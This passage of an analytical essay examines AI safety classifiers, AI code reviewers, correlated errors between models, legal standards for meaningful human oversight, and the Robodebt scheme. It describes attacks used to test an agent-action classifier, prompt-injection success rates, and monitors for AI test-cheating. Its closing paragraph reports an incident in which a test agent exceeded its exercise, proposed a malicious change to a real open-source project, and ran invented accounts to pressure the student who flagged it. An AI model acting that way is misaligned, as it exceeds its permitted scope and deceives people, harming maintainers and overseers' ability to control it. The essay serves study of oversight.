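The AI grader could bias the comparison too. If it tends to overlook the same kinds of harm as auto mode's classifier, it will miss much of the harm that auto mode lets through, and the 2.4% will be too low. This would affect the manual sessions less, since people made the decisions in those. Differences in flagging, users and grading would have to be fairly large to produce the whole gap, but the published figures do not rule that out. A trial that assigned the mode at random and had people grade a sample of all sessions would provide much stronger evidence.

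### Tests by outside companies

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to find ones that auto mode would allow. It showed Anthropic some that worked, and Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

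Anthropic had seen some of these attacks while making the changes, so a separate set that Apollo withheld is a better test. On that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. If the old version missed 120 attacks out of 1,000, the new one would miss about 60 of those and about 18 others, or 7.8%. The improvement therefore seems to extend to new attacks. Anthropic does not report whether the new version blocks more harmless actions. It warns that 7% is not an estimate for ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weak points.

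Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that an agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the same models with no check, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The effect of an AI reviewer was clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time with no check and 5.8% of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer, a reduction of about 70%.

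### Machines that review machine-written code

AI reviewers also examine finished code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.83 million pull requests that agents had written between January 2024 and April 2026. AI systems had reviewed 248,641 (8.8%) of them. The number of these AI-reviewed pull requests rose from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to about 80,000 in the third.

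Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's records covered only reviews by AI systems, so a person may also have reviewed the same code. This probably happened often, since Agarwal and colleagues found that by early 2026 only about 14% of agents' merged pull requests had no human review. The count of AI reviews is also a minimum, because it includes only public projects and only products that leave a recognisable signature.

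The same product wrote and reviewed the code in 208,145 cases, or 84% of those with an AI review. Most of these came from GitHub's Copilot. A product may use several AI models, and different products may use the same one, so the 84% does not show how often a model reviewed its own work. There is no obvious sign that products review their own code more leniently. Of the four products that reviewed enough of both their own and others' code, three left 58% to 65% more comments, on average, on their own changes, though those changes may have been larger. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb did not know which changes contained defects, so they could not test whether the reviewers missed them.

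### How much a second checker adds

Suppose an insurer uses two AI reviewers to check claims, and each misses 10% of the errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same error 1% of the time (10% × 10%). But a badly scanned letter may mislead both, or both may have learned the same false rule from the same websites. Errors that two checkers tend to make on the same cases are called correlated errors.

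If both checkers have the same miss rate m, and the correlation between their misses is r, then

share of errors that both miss = m² + r·m(1 − m)

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from whatever the checkers have in common. With r = 0 their misses are independent, and with r = 1 they miss exactly the same errors. For m = 10%:

| Correlation r | Both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
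|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Out of 1,000 errors, the first reviewer misses 100. At r = 0.5, the second also misses 55 of these, even though it misses only 10% of errors overall. An insurer that multiplied the two miss rates would expect 10 errors to get through. The second reviewer still nearly halves the number of missed errors, but it provides much less protection than the insurer would expect from its test results.

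An AI reviewer that catches 90% of clerks' mistakes may catch far fewer of those made by a similar AI model, because whatever misled the model may also mislead the reviewer. To learn how often the reviewer will miss errors in use, the insurer has to test it on errors from the system it will check.

### How similar AI models' errors are

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this similarity. They started from an existing measure:

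similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement here means both models are right or both are wrong. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly would agree on 82% of them by chance (81% both right, 1% both wrong). If they actually agree on 91%, they exceed chance by 9 percentage points out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 9 ÷ 18 = 0.5. When two models have equal error rates, this number is the same as r. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to include how confident each model was.

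The researchers then had nine AI models judge other models' answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models rated a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model from Meta as 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate. Among 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The study used exam-style questions, and the models are now old.

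Other researchers have compared models' errors with what would be expected if the models erred independently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed 71 models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges labelled about 1,000 items. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, counted how often language models repeated the mistakes that two inexpensive AI classifiers had made most confidently.

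| Measurement | If errors were independent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two models that are both wrong give the same answer (Kim and colleagues) | 33% | 60% |
| All nine judges are wrong about an item (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 51 in 1,000 |
| Language models repeat a classifier's most confident errors (Rao and Callison-Burch) | 50% and 48% | 96% and 86.5% |

Models bought from different suppliers can still make the same errors. When a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

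Adding more judges soon adds little. The average correlation among the nine judges was 0.391, so by a standard formula they are worth about 2.2 independent judges (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391)). With the same correlation, 100 judges would be worth about 2.5. Voting can also do harm when weaker models overrule a stronger one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but voting gave no way to tell which one.

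Companies can also send only doubtful cases to a stronger model. When Rao and Callison-Burch tried this, accuracy was at most 2.7 percentage points higher than with the best single judge, because the stronger models were mostly wrong on the same cases. Some of that overlap may come from the human labels. Many of the criteria were matters of taste, and the AI judges may all have interpreted them more strictly than the human raters did.

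### AI reviewers and plausible but wrong code

A November 2026 experiment came closer to everyday code review. For *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) collected 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a widely used tool for building websites. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but stricter tests or a later inspection showed that 55 were wrong. Three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models, which could run the code, reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort.

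The reviewers accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong changes and rejected 6% to 20% of the correct ones, depending on the model and the effort. More effort helped. If a sixth of incoming changes were wrong, a project that relied on the best reviewer alone would reduce the share of wrong changes among those it accepts from 16.7% to 8.8%, or about one in 11.

The results also allow an estimate of r. The largest model, at medium effort, accepted 26 of the 55 wrong changes, and the smallest, at high effort, accepted 28. If their errors were independent, both would have accepted about 13 of the same changes. They both accepted 21, which gives a correlation of about 0.57. A project that required both to approve would let through only five fewer wrong changes than the larger model alone. Both models come from the same company, and errors might overlap less between models from different companies.

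Shen and colleagues note that, for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the stricter test may require something the original request did not, which is a good reason to treat all of these numbers with caution. A reviewer that accepts such a change may be right, and two reviewers that both accept it may be judging well rather than sharing a blind spot. The request clearly required what the test checked in only six cases, and the larger model accepted just one of those six changes at medium effort.

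In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong change, the reviewer described the defect and approved the change anyway. This resembles auto mode's misses, where the classifier detected the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. In both cases, the AI reviewer often found the problem but had difficulty deciding whether it mattered to the person who had asked for the work.

### What is left for people to do

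An AI reviewer may be unable to recognize an error unless someone supplies the rule it breaks. Zietsman (2026) planted errors in short programs, each an error only under the rules of a particular profession. One error swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. A Claude model marked the swapped values correct in all five attempts, while Google's Gemini caught the error every time. Four AI reviewers missed a violation of a medical coding rule in every attempt. Automatic tests written from the rules caught every error, though Zietsman wrote them knowing where the errors were. The experiments are very small, and Zietsman calls them directional evidence. Even so, no reviewer can apply an unpublished rule, such as an insurer's internal policy on water damage, unless someone supplies it.

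In auto mode, people set the rules by listing which outside services the agent may trust and adding categories to block or allow. By default, the agent trusts only the code repository in use. A careless entry in this list affects every session that uses it, not just one action as a careless approval would, so the rules deserve more time than an individual request and a second reader.

People also judge the cases that the AI reviewer sends back. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. At the error rates Anthropic measured, auto mode would block about eight of these and 40 harmless ones. A person could study those 48 cases properly, which is far more realistic than studying all 10,000. But five out of six would be false alarms, so the person may come to expect false alarms. The payroll company Gusto found at least one block in about 10% of its sessions, which Anthropic presents as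 evidence that the check is useful. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, though, false alarms alone would produce at least one block in about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless actions.

The third task is to audit the reviewer by finding the errors it allows. In the example, about two dangerous actions remain among almost 10,000 allowed ones, so a random sample of 500 has only about a one-in-ten chance of containing either. Testing the reviewer on known cases is more efficient. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with a monitor that looks for AI models cheating in tests. AISI staff identified examples of cheating by hand and used them to estimate how many the monitor missed. AISI still treats the monitor's counts as minimums because the monitor may miss some attempts.

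Known cases include only the kinds of error that people have already noticed or imagined. An organisation might therefore use a second AI model to look for others, but the two models' errors may be correlated. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes checks that look for contradictions in models' answers, since if a model's answers include both a claim and its opposite, one of them must be wrong. These checks fail when models share an error and apply it consistently, because their answers then contain no contradiction.

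People who build and run such monitors also expect some of them to get weaker. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports a growing concern at Anthropic that reading models' outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* examines how oversight could degrade.

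### The same erosion one level up

Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2026), in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, surveyed 100 developers at five companies. In five years, 47% expected to spend more time on code review and 23% expected to spend less. Many thought that people would remain responsible for the result, and one predicted that people would have to review both the code and the AI system's review of it.

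The person who audits an AI reviewer has a harder job than the person it replaced. Suppose the imaginary insurer handles 1,200 claims a day and its claims system gets 24 of them (2%) wrong. An adjuster who checks 50 claims a day comes across about one error daily. Then the insurer adds an AI reviewer that catches 90% of the errors, and the adjuster checks 50 of the claims it has passed. Two or three errors a day remain, so the adjuster comes across one about every ten working days. If the adjuster recognises half of these, they correct about one error a month.

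The insurer is much safer than before, as long as the reviewer keeps working. But a manager who sees one correction a month may cut the sample to ten claims a day, and an adjuster who almost never finds an error may start to skim. To reduce false alarms, somebody adds a large repair firm to the list of trusted senders, and the reviewer stops examining its invoices. The new adjusters have never decided a claim themselves. If an update then makes the reviewer miss half of the errors instead of a tenth, 12 wrong claims a day go through. An adjuster who checks ten claims a day and still recognises half of the errors would find about one every 20 working days, so the manager would still see one correction a month.

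## When a human check exists in law but not in practice

The manager who sees one correction a month can still truthfully tell a regulator that a person reviews the AI system's decisions. Whether this satisfies the law depends on how the law defines review. Suppose a statute lets an insurer refuse a claim only if an employee has approved the refusal. In one office, the reviewer catches half of the wrong refusals, and in another, the reviewer clicks "approve" on everything. Both offices comply, and an inspector who compared their procedures, job descriptions and signed forms would find no difference.

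Such a rule requires only that a reviewer be present. To require that the reviewer catch errors, somebody would have to find out which decisions were wrong, which takes far more work than checking for a signature. Lawmakers have tried to close this gap with words such as "meaningful" and "effective", and how much these words achieve depends on the evidence that courts and regulators accept.

### When a score counts as the decision

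Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

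The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by putting an employee at the end of the process and saying that the employee decides. Germany's largest credit agency, SCHUFA, made a similar argument when it told a loan applicant that its customers made the actual decisions. A lender had refused the applicant, known in court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she had asked the agency what data it held and how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret.

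The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

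The judges were also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ would have a right to an explanation from the bank, but the bank could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it would not have made the decision.

The judgment makes it harder to hide an automated decision behind a person who always follows it. But as the legal site Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about the banks. Somebody has to establish how often people follow a score, and the court set no percentage. The court also stressed that three parties were involved. The same reasoning could apply when an insurer's own software recommends a refusal and its own adjuster signs it, but that is less clear.

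The test also measures how much the score influences decisions, not how well staff review them. Banks might follow a score in 98% of cases because their staff never think about it, or because it is usually right. A clerk who approved one in ten low-scoring applicants at random would make the bank less dependent on the score without checking anything.

The EDPS advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to assume, as a precaution, that the system decides by itself and to design their oversight accordingly. It describes HART, a risk tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to help decide whether to charge suspects or send them to a rehabilitation programme. Officers had the final say but frequently followed the tool, an arrangement some researchers call "quasi-automation".

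### What the AI Act requires of providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops a high-risk system, and the deployer, which uses it. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. The imaginary insurer's household claims system would probably not count as high-risk, because the only insurance uses the Act lists are pricing and risk assessment for life and health policies.

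According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
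- stop the system safely

The deployer's main duty, set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*, is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present certain serious risks, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

These duties cover some of the conditions for effective oversight better than others. Authority and a working stop button give the reviewer causal power, and training and interpretable output help with epistemic access. But neither article sets a minimum time per case or forbids bonuses for speed. A regulator could argue that a reviewer with four seconds per case lacks "necessary support", but might not succeed.

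The provision on automation bias is weaker than it looks. It requires the provider to enable reviewers to *remain aware* of the bias, which a provider might try to do with a training video and an on-screen warning. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that training and instructions do not prevent the bias. The duty also falls on the provider, although the deployer controls much of what makes the bias worse, such as workload and targets.

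For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 also bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But if both see the same suggested match, they may make the same mistake. EU or national law can also waive the two-person requirement for police, border and asylum work if it would be disproportionate.

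None of these requirements apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but that July the European Union amended the Act to delay them. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company could therefore use an older hiring tool for years without having to meet Article 14.

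Regulators will need a way to tell effective oversight from a convincing description of it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily do this. An inspector can check that a stop button works by pressing it, but has to watch a reviewer deal with a fault to find out whether that reviewer would press it in time.

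### British and American tests

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22 through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Under its rules on automated decisions, fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Ministers can define by regulation which cases count as meaningful.

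The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, covers the new rules in its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Elsewhere, the ICO says the critical question is whether a person can really influence the decision before it is applied, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. This test is close to Sterz and colleagues' conditions, but a person who can change a decision may still never do so.

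The ICO had earlier taken the view that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2019). The second condition matters because reviewers may have good reasons to agree with a good system. An office that keeps short written reasons could show that its staff assessed the output, unless they copied those reasons from the system.

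Organisations often misjudge whether their decisions are solely automated. According to the legal publisher Chambers, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and found that many were likely relying on solely automated decisions in recruitment. Many of these employers had described their tools as decision support, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. In May 2026, the ICO (2026) also noted evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

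An employer that fails the test has not necessarily broken the law. The old Article 22 prohibited solely automated decisions unless an exception applied. The new UK rules mostly permit them, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them give their views, get a human to intervene and contest the result. The UK now relies more on the people affected to challenge wrong decisions afterwards.

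The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no *opportunity* for a person to accept, reject or influence the decision. If an officer could have intervened, the decision does not count as entirely automated, even if the officer never looked at it.

California has a more specific rule for health insurance. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI and other software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified professional must decide, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Insurers must also periodically review how well the software performs.

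Cigna's doctors signed denials in an average of 1.2 seconds, and could hardly have considered all of this in that time. It is harder to tell whether a doctor has considered it after opening the file for 30 seconds with the software's recommendation on the screen. SB 1120 sets no minimum time for a review, and it requires insurers to measure the software's performance but not the doctors'.

| Rule | What counts as human involvement | Does a reviewer who always agrees satisfy it? |
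|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 after SCHUFA | A decision that does not draw strongly on an automated score | Probably not, if the score comes from another company |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competent, trained people with authority and a system they can oversee | Possibly, since neither article sets a required rate of detection |
| UK, most organisations | "Meaningful" involvement | Only with evidence of real assessment, but the decision may be lawful without it |
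| UK, intelligence services | An opportunity to influence the decision | Yes |
| California SB 1120 | A qualified professional who considers the patient's own case | Yes, if the reviewer really considers each case |

### Whether oversight rules protect people or systems

Ben Green, a technology policy researcher, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others require meaningful human input. Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies then make a flawed algorithm look acceptable, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person who supervises the algorithm.

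In a 2016 Wisconsin case, Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the judge had seen a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program whose method was a trade secret. The state's supreme court allowed judges to use such scores as long as the scores did not determine the sentence and came with written warnings about their limits. The court accepted the tool partly because judges kept their discretion, although nobody had shown that judges could tell a bad score from a good one.

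Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and then provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could review both before the agency adopted the system. This would stop an agency from treating a reviewer's presence as proof of safety. It would also be slow and expensive, and might delay systems that make fewer mistakes than the officials they replace. Green's claim that oversight rules legitimise bad systems is hard to test, because an agency might have adopted the same system without such a rule.

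In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over what happened. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. By absorbing the blame, the operator can protect the reputation of the technology and its maker. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and Air France Flight 447.

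The legal aftermath of the Uber crash in Tempe partly fits Elish's account. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, even though safety investigators also faulted it. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. But she had been watching television, so she was not simply a scapegoat. Elish's cases show how blame can shift to an operator, but a few well-known accidents are not enough to tell how often this happens.

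Despite both arguments, there is a good case for requiring a named person. Without one, someone who has lost a benefit or been denied treatment may be told only that the system decided. A named doctor can explain the decision, reverse it, testify in court and lose a licence for signing carelessly, which gives the doctor a reason to look at the case. Even a neglected requirement can be useful later, as when Cigna's own rule requiring a human doctor let some patients go ahead with their lawsuit.

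But in that case the rule helped patients hold the company to account, and the company had decided how the doctors would work. A name on a form is much less useful if it only directs the complaint to an employee who had four seconds for the review and no authority. The EDPS warns against using a human in the process to deflect accountability in this way. An organisation could avoid this by also naming the manager who sets the reviewers' workload, so that a patient's lawyer knows whom to ask about the time limit.

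### The check that Robodebt removed

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, an agency removed a human check and relied on the people affected to find the errors. In July 2023, a royal commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Australian welfare payments depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's data gave income over longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt's error was to divide the total evenly across the fortnights. For example, a woman might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half. Under simplified rules, she would be entitled to $500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar she earned above $100 in that fortnight.

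| | Actual figures | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefits | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | $500 | $500 |
| Debt after 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

She reported her income correctly and owes nothing, but the calculation produces a debt of $5,850.

Before Robodebt, a mismatch between tax and welfare records was only a reason to investigate. A compliance officer looked at the case, contacted the recipient and could require an employer to provide payroll records. The department did this for about 20,000 cases a year. The scheme's online version, which began in 2016, removed most of this work, and at its peak the department started about 20,000 cases a week.

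Recipients now had to find the errors. A letter asked them to confirm or correct their income online, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier. Those who could not find old payslips, or who had moved and never received the letter, could be given a debt based on averaged income. The department no longer looked for the evidence itself, although it, unlike recipients, had the legal power to demand it from employers.

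The EDPS focuses on staff who processed debts without proper review. The commission's account suggests that even careful staff would not have solved the problem by checking the arithmetic, because it was usually correct. They would have had to question the method or obtain the payroll records, and the scheme saved money because staff no longer obtained those records.

People inside and outside the government noticed the problem long before the scheme ended:

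| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers doubt that averaging is lawful | The cabinet approves the scheme in 2015 without learning of the advice |
| March 2017 | A tribunal member rules that averaging alone cannot prove a debt | The department does not appeal, and continues |
| April 2017 | The national ombudsman criticises how the scheme treats people, but does not settle whether it is lawful | The department improves its letters and website, and continues |
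| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice finds no legal basis for averaging | The department never asks for a final version |
| February 2019 | A recipient, Madeleine Masterton, sues | The department recalculates her debt as zero, so her case never settles the question |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concludes that averaging alone is not enough | The government stops relying on it in November |

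The online scheme lasted more than three years, and averaging ended two years and eight months after the first tribunal ruling. A second lawsuit, which legal aid lawyers brought for Deanna Amato, prompted the Solicitor-General's opinion. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. When a federal judge approved a class-action settlement in 2021, he put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people.

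Robodebt did not involve AI. It matched records and did a division that a recipient could repeat on paper, yet it took years to stop. If a machine-learning model had produced the figure, a recipient might have been unable to work out where it came from. A better model might have produced fewer false debts, but the remaining ones would have been harder to recognise as the result of one shared mistake.

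### Why appeals catch few errors

An appeal begins only if someone notices an error, has a reason to object and has the time to pursue it. In the formula for the share of errors stopped, coverage therefore depends on the people affected, who are often ill, poor or busy. If an agency makes 1,000 wrong decisions, 10% of the people affected appeal and half of those win, appeals correct 50 of the errors. Few people appeal against an error in their favour, such as an overpayment.

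An appeal also comes after the decision. By then, the agency may have taken a person's tax refund to collect a mistaken debt, or a patient may have gone months without treatment. Being able to reverse a decision therefore helps less when the harm is hard to undo.

The organisation can also correct one case without fixing the cause. The tribunal member who ruled against Robodebt sat at a level that did not publish its decisions, so other recipients and their lawyers did not learn of the ruling. An appeal by the department could have produced a public decision for others to use. Instead, the department accepted individual defeats, which let it keep using the method on everyone who had not appealed. The royal commission recommended publishing important decisions at that level of the tribunal.

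Appeals are also a poor measure of how many errors a system makes. Suppose an insurer refuses 10,000 claims, 1,000 of them wrongly. If 5% of the wrongly refused customers appeal and 1% of the others do, there are 140 appeals. A tribunal that made no mistakes would overturn 50 of them, or 36%, although only 10% of the refusals were wrong. If few customers appeal, a manager may conclude that the system works well when customers have given up.

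Complaints can work quickly when people get their results at the same time and have something to compare them with. In 2020 Ofqual, the English exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise grades after the government cancelled exams because of the pandemic. The EDPS recounts that about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change the algorithm. Students protested, and the government went back to teachers' grades four days after the A-level results came out. The students had all received their results on the same day and could compare them with their teachers' predictions. Robodebt letters went out one at a time over several years, to people who mostly did not know each other and had no correct figure to compare with the debt.

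An agency can learn more from appeals by treating each successful one as a sign of a wider fault. If a tribunal cancels ten debts because they were calculated by averaging income, staff can search for every other debt calculated that way. This requires someone with the authority to stop the whole process, which Robodebt's tribunal members did not have.

### The UK's proposal for international principles

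On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027 and wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

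The first guardrail is about whether people can actually tell when a system is going wrong and step in. The broader principle that humans must "always retain control" is easier to satisfy on paper. A government could pass a law giving a named official the power to switch a system off, and declare that humans are in control. But the official might not learn of a fault in time, or a hospital might be unable to manage without the system that day.

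The announcement does not explain how to measure either ability. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and those details could lead to a real test. For example, a standard could require a developer to introduce a fault without warning its supervisors, then report how long they took to notice and stop it. Or it could require the developer only to appoint a supervisor and write a procedure, which would be much easier for G20 governments to agree on and verify.

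The second kind of standard would add little in countries that already have such a rule. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries that require human involvement in AI-driven decisions, though less specifically than the EU does.

A performance test could also produce results that governments do not want. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the AI Security Institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. If a developer's supervisors failed such a test, governments would have to decide whether the developer could keep running the system. The announcement does not cover what would happen after a failed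 test.

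## What keeps human supervision effective

A standard that tested supervisors' performance might show that some AI systems make better decisions without human review. An organisation should therefore find out whether a reviewer improves its decisions before trying to make that reviewer more alert.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people, an AI system, and the two together did the same task. It reports the differences in standard deviations as Hedges' g, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

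The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). People had the final say in more than 95% of these combinations, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that those who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the machine. They cite an experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks:

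| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% correct | 81% | 90% |

People's changes to the AI's answers reduced the number of correct answers by four per 100 hotel reviews but increased it by 17 per 100 birds.

Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. People again did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35).

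AI agents did the searching and data extraction for the newer analysis, and researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the underlying numbers may be wrong. But the analysis found the same pattern as the conventional one in an almost entirely different set of studies, which makes the pattern more credible. If the pattern continues to hold as AI systems improve, giving a person the final say will lower average performance on more tasks.

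However, a reviewer who makes decisions less accurate on average can still make the system safer. Suppose a reviewer wrongly changes 100 correct payments in a year, at a cost of $50 each, but stops one mistaken payment of $50,000. The insurer saves $45,000 before the reviewer's salary. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of effective oversight: taking over when the system fails, catching its errors, and working with it so well that the two outperform either alone. The pooled results concern the last and most demanding level, and a reviewer who falls short of it can still be worth employing.

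### What a reviewer has to contribute

A reviewer who has only the information the system had, and worse judgement, is unlikely to improve its decisions. Reviewers need either independent information, such as from a phone call to the plumber in the kitchen claim, or better judgement than the system on at least some cases. If their judgement is better on only some cases, someone also has to be able to identify those cases in advance.

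Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of 1,000 claims come with handwritten letters, which the system reads badly:

| Who decides | Correct, 50 handwritten claims | Correct, 950 other claims | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 35 | 925 | 960 |
| Adjuster | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Adjuster for handwritten claims, system for the rest | 45 | 925 | 970 |

The adjuster is worse than the system overall, but the office does best when the adjuster decides the handwritten claims. *AutoAnalysis* offers some support for this arrangement, because it found that people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. That finding is exploratory, since the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, which is too few to tell whether the division itself helped.

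Better information and judgement help only if the reviewer has time to use them. The operator of the C-RAM gun system has half a second to overrule the machine, so even an excellent judge of incoming rockets could add very little.

In a case from July 2026, a person had all three advantages. AISI was testing AI agents' hacking abilities. The agents had internet access, and some safety filters were switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model went beyond the exercise, proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project, and then invented people to press for the change. Reuters (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student, spotted the problem and posted a warning. Two accounts, both run by the agent, argued in detail that he was wrong. He began to doubt himself, checked with Anthropic's Claude chatbot, and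 stood by his warning. The project's maintainer rejected the change.

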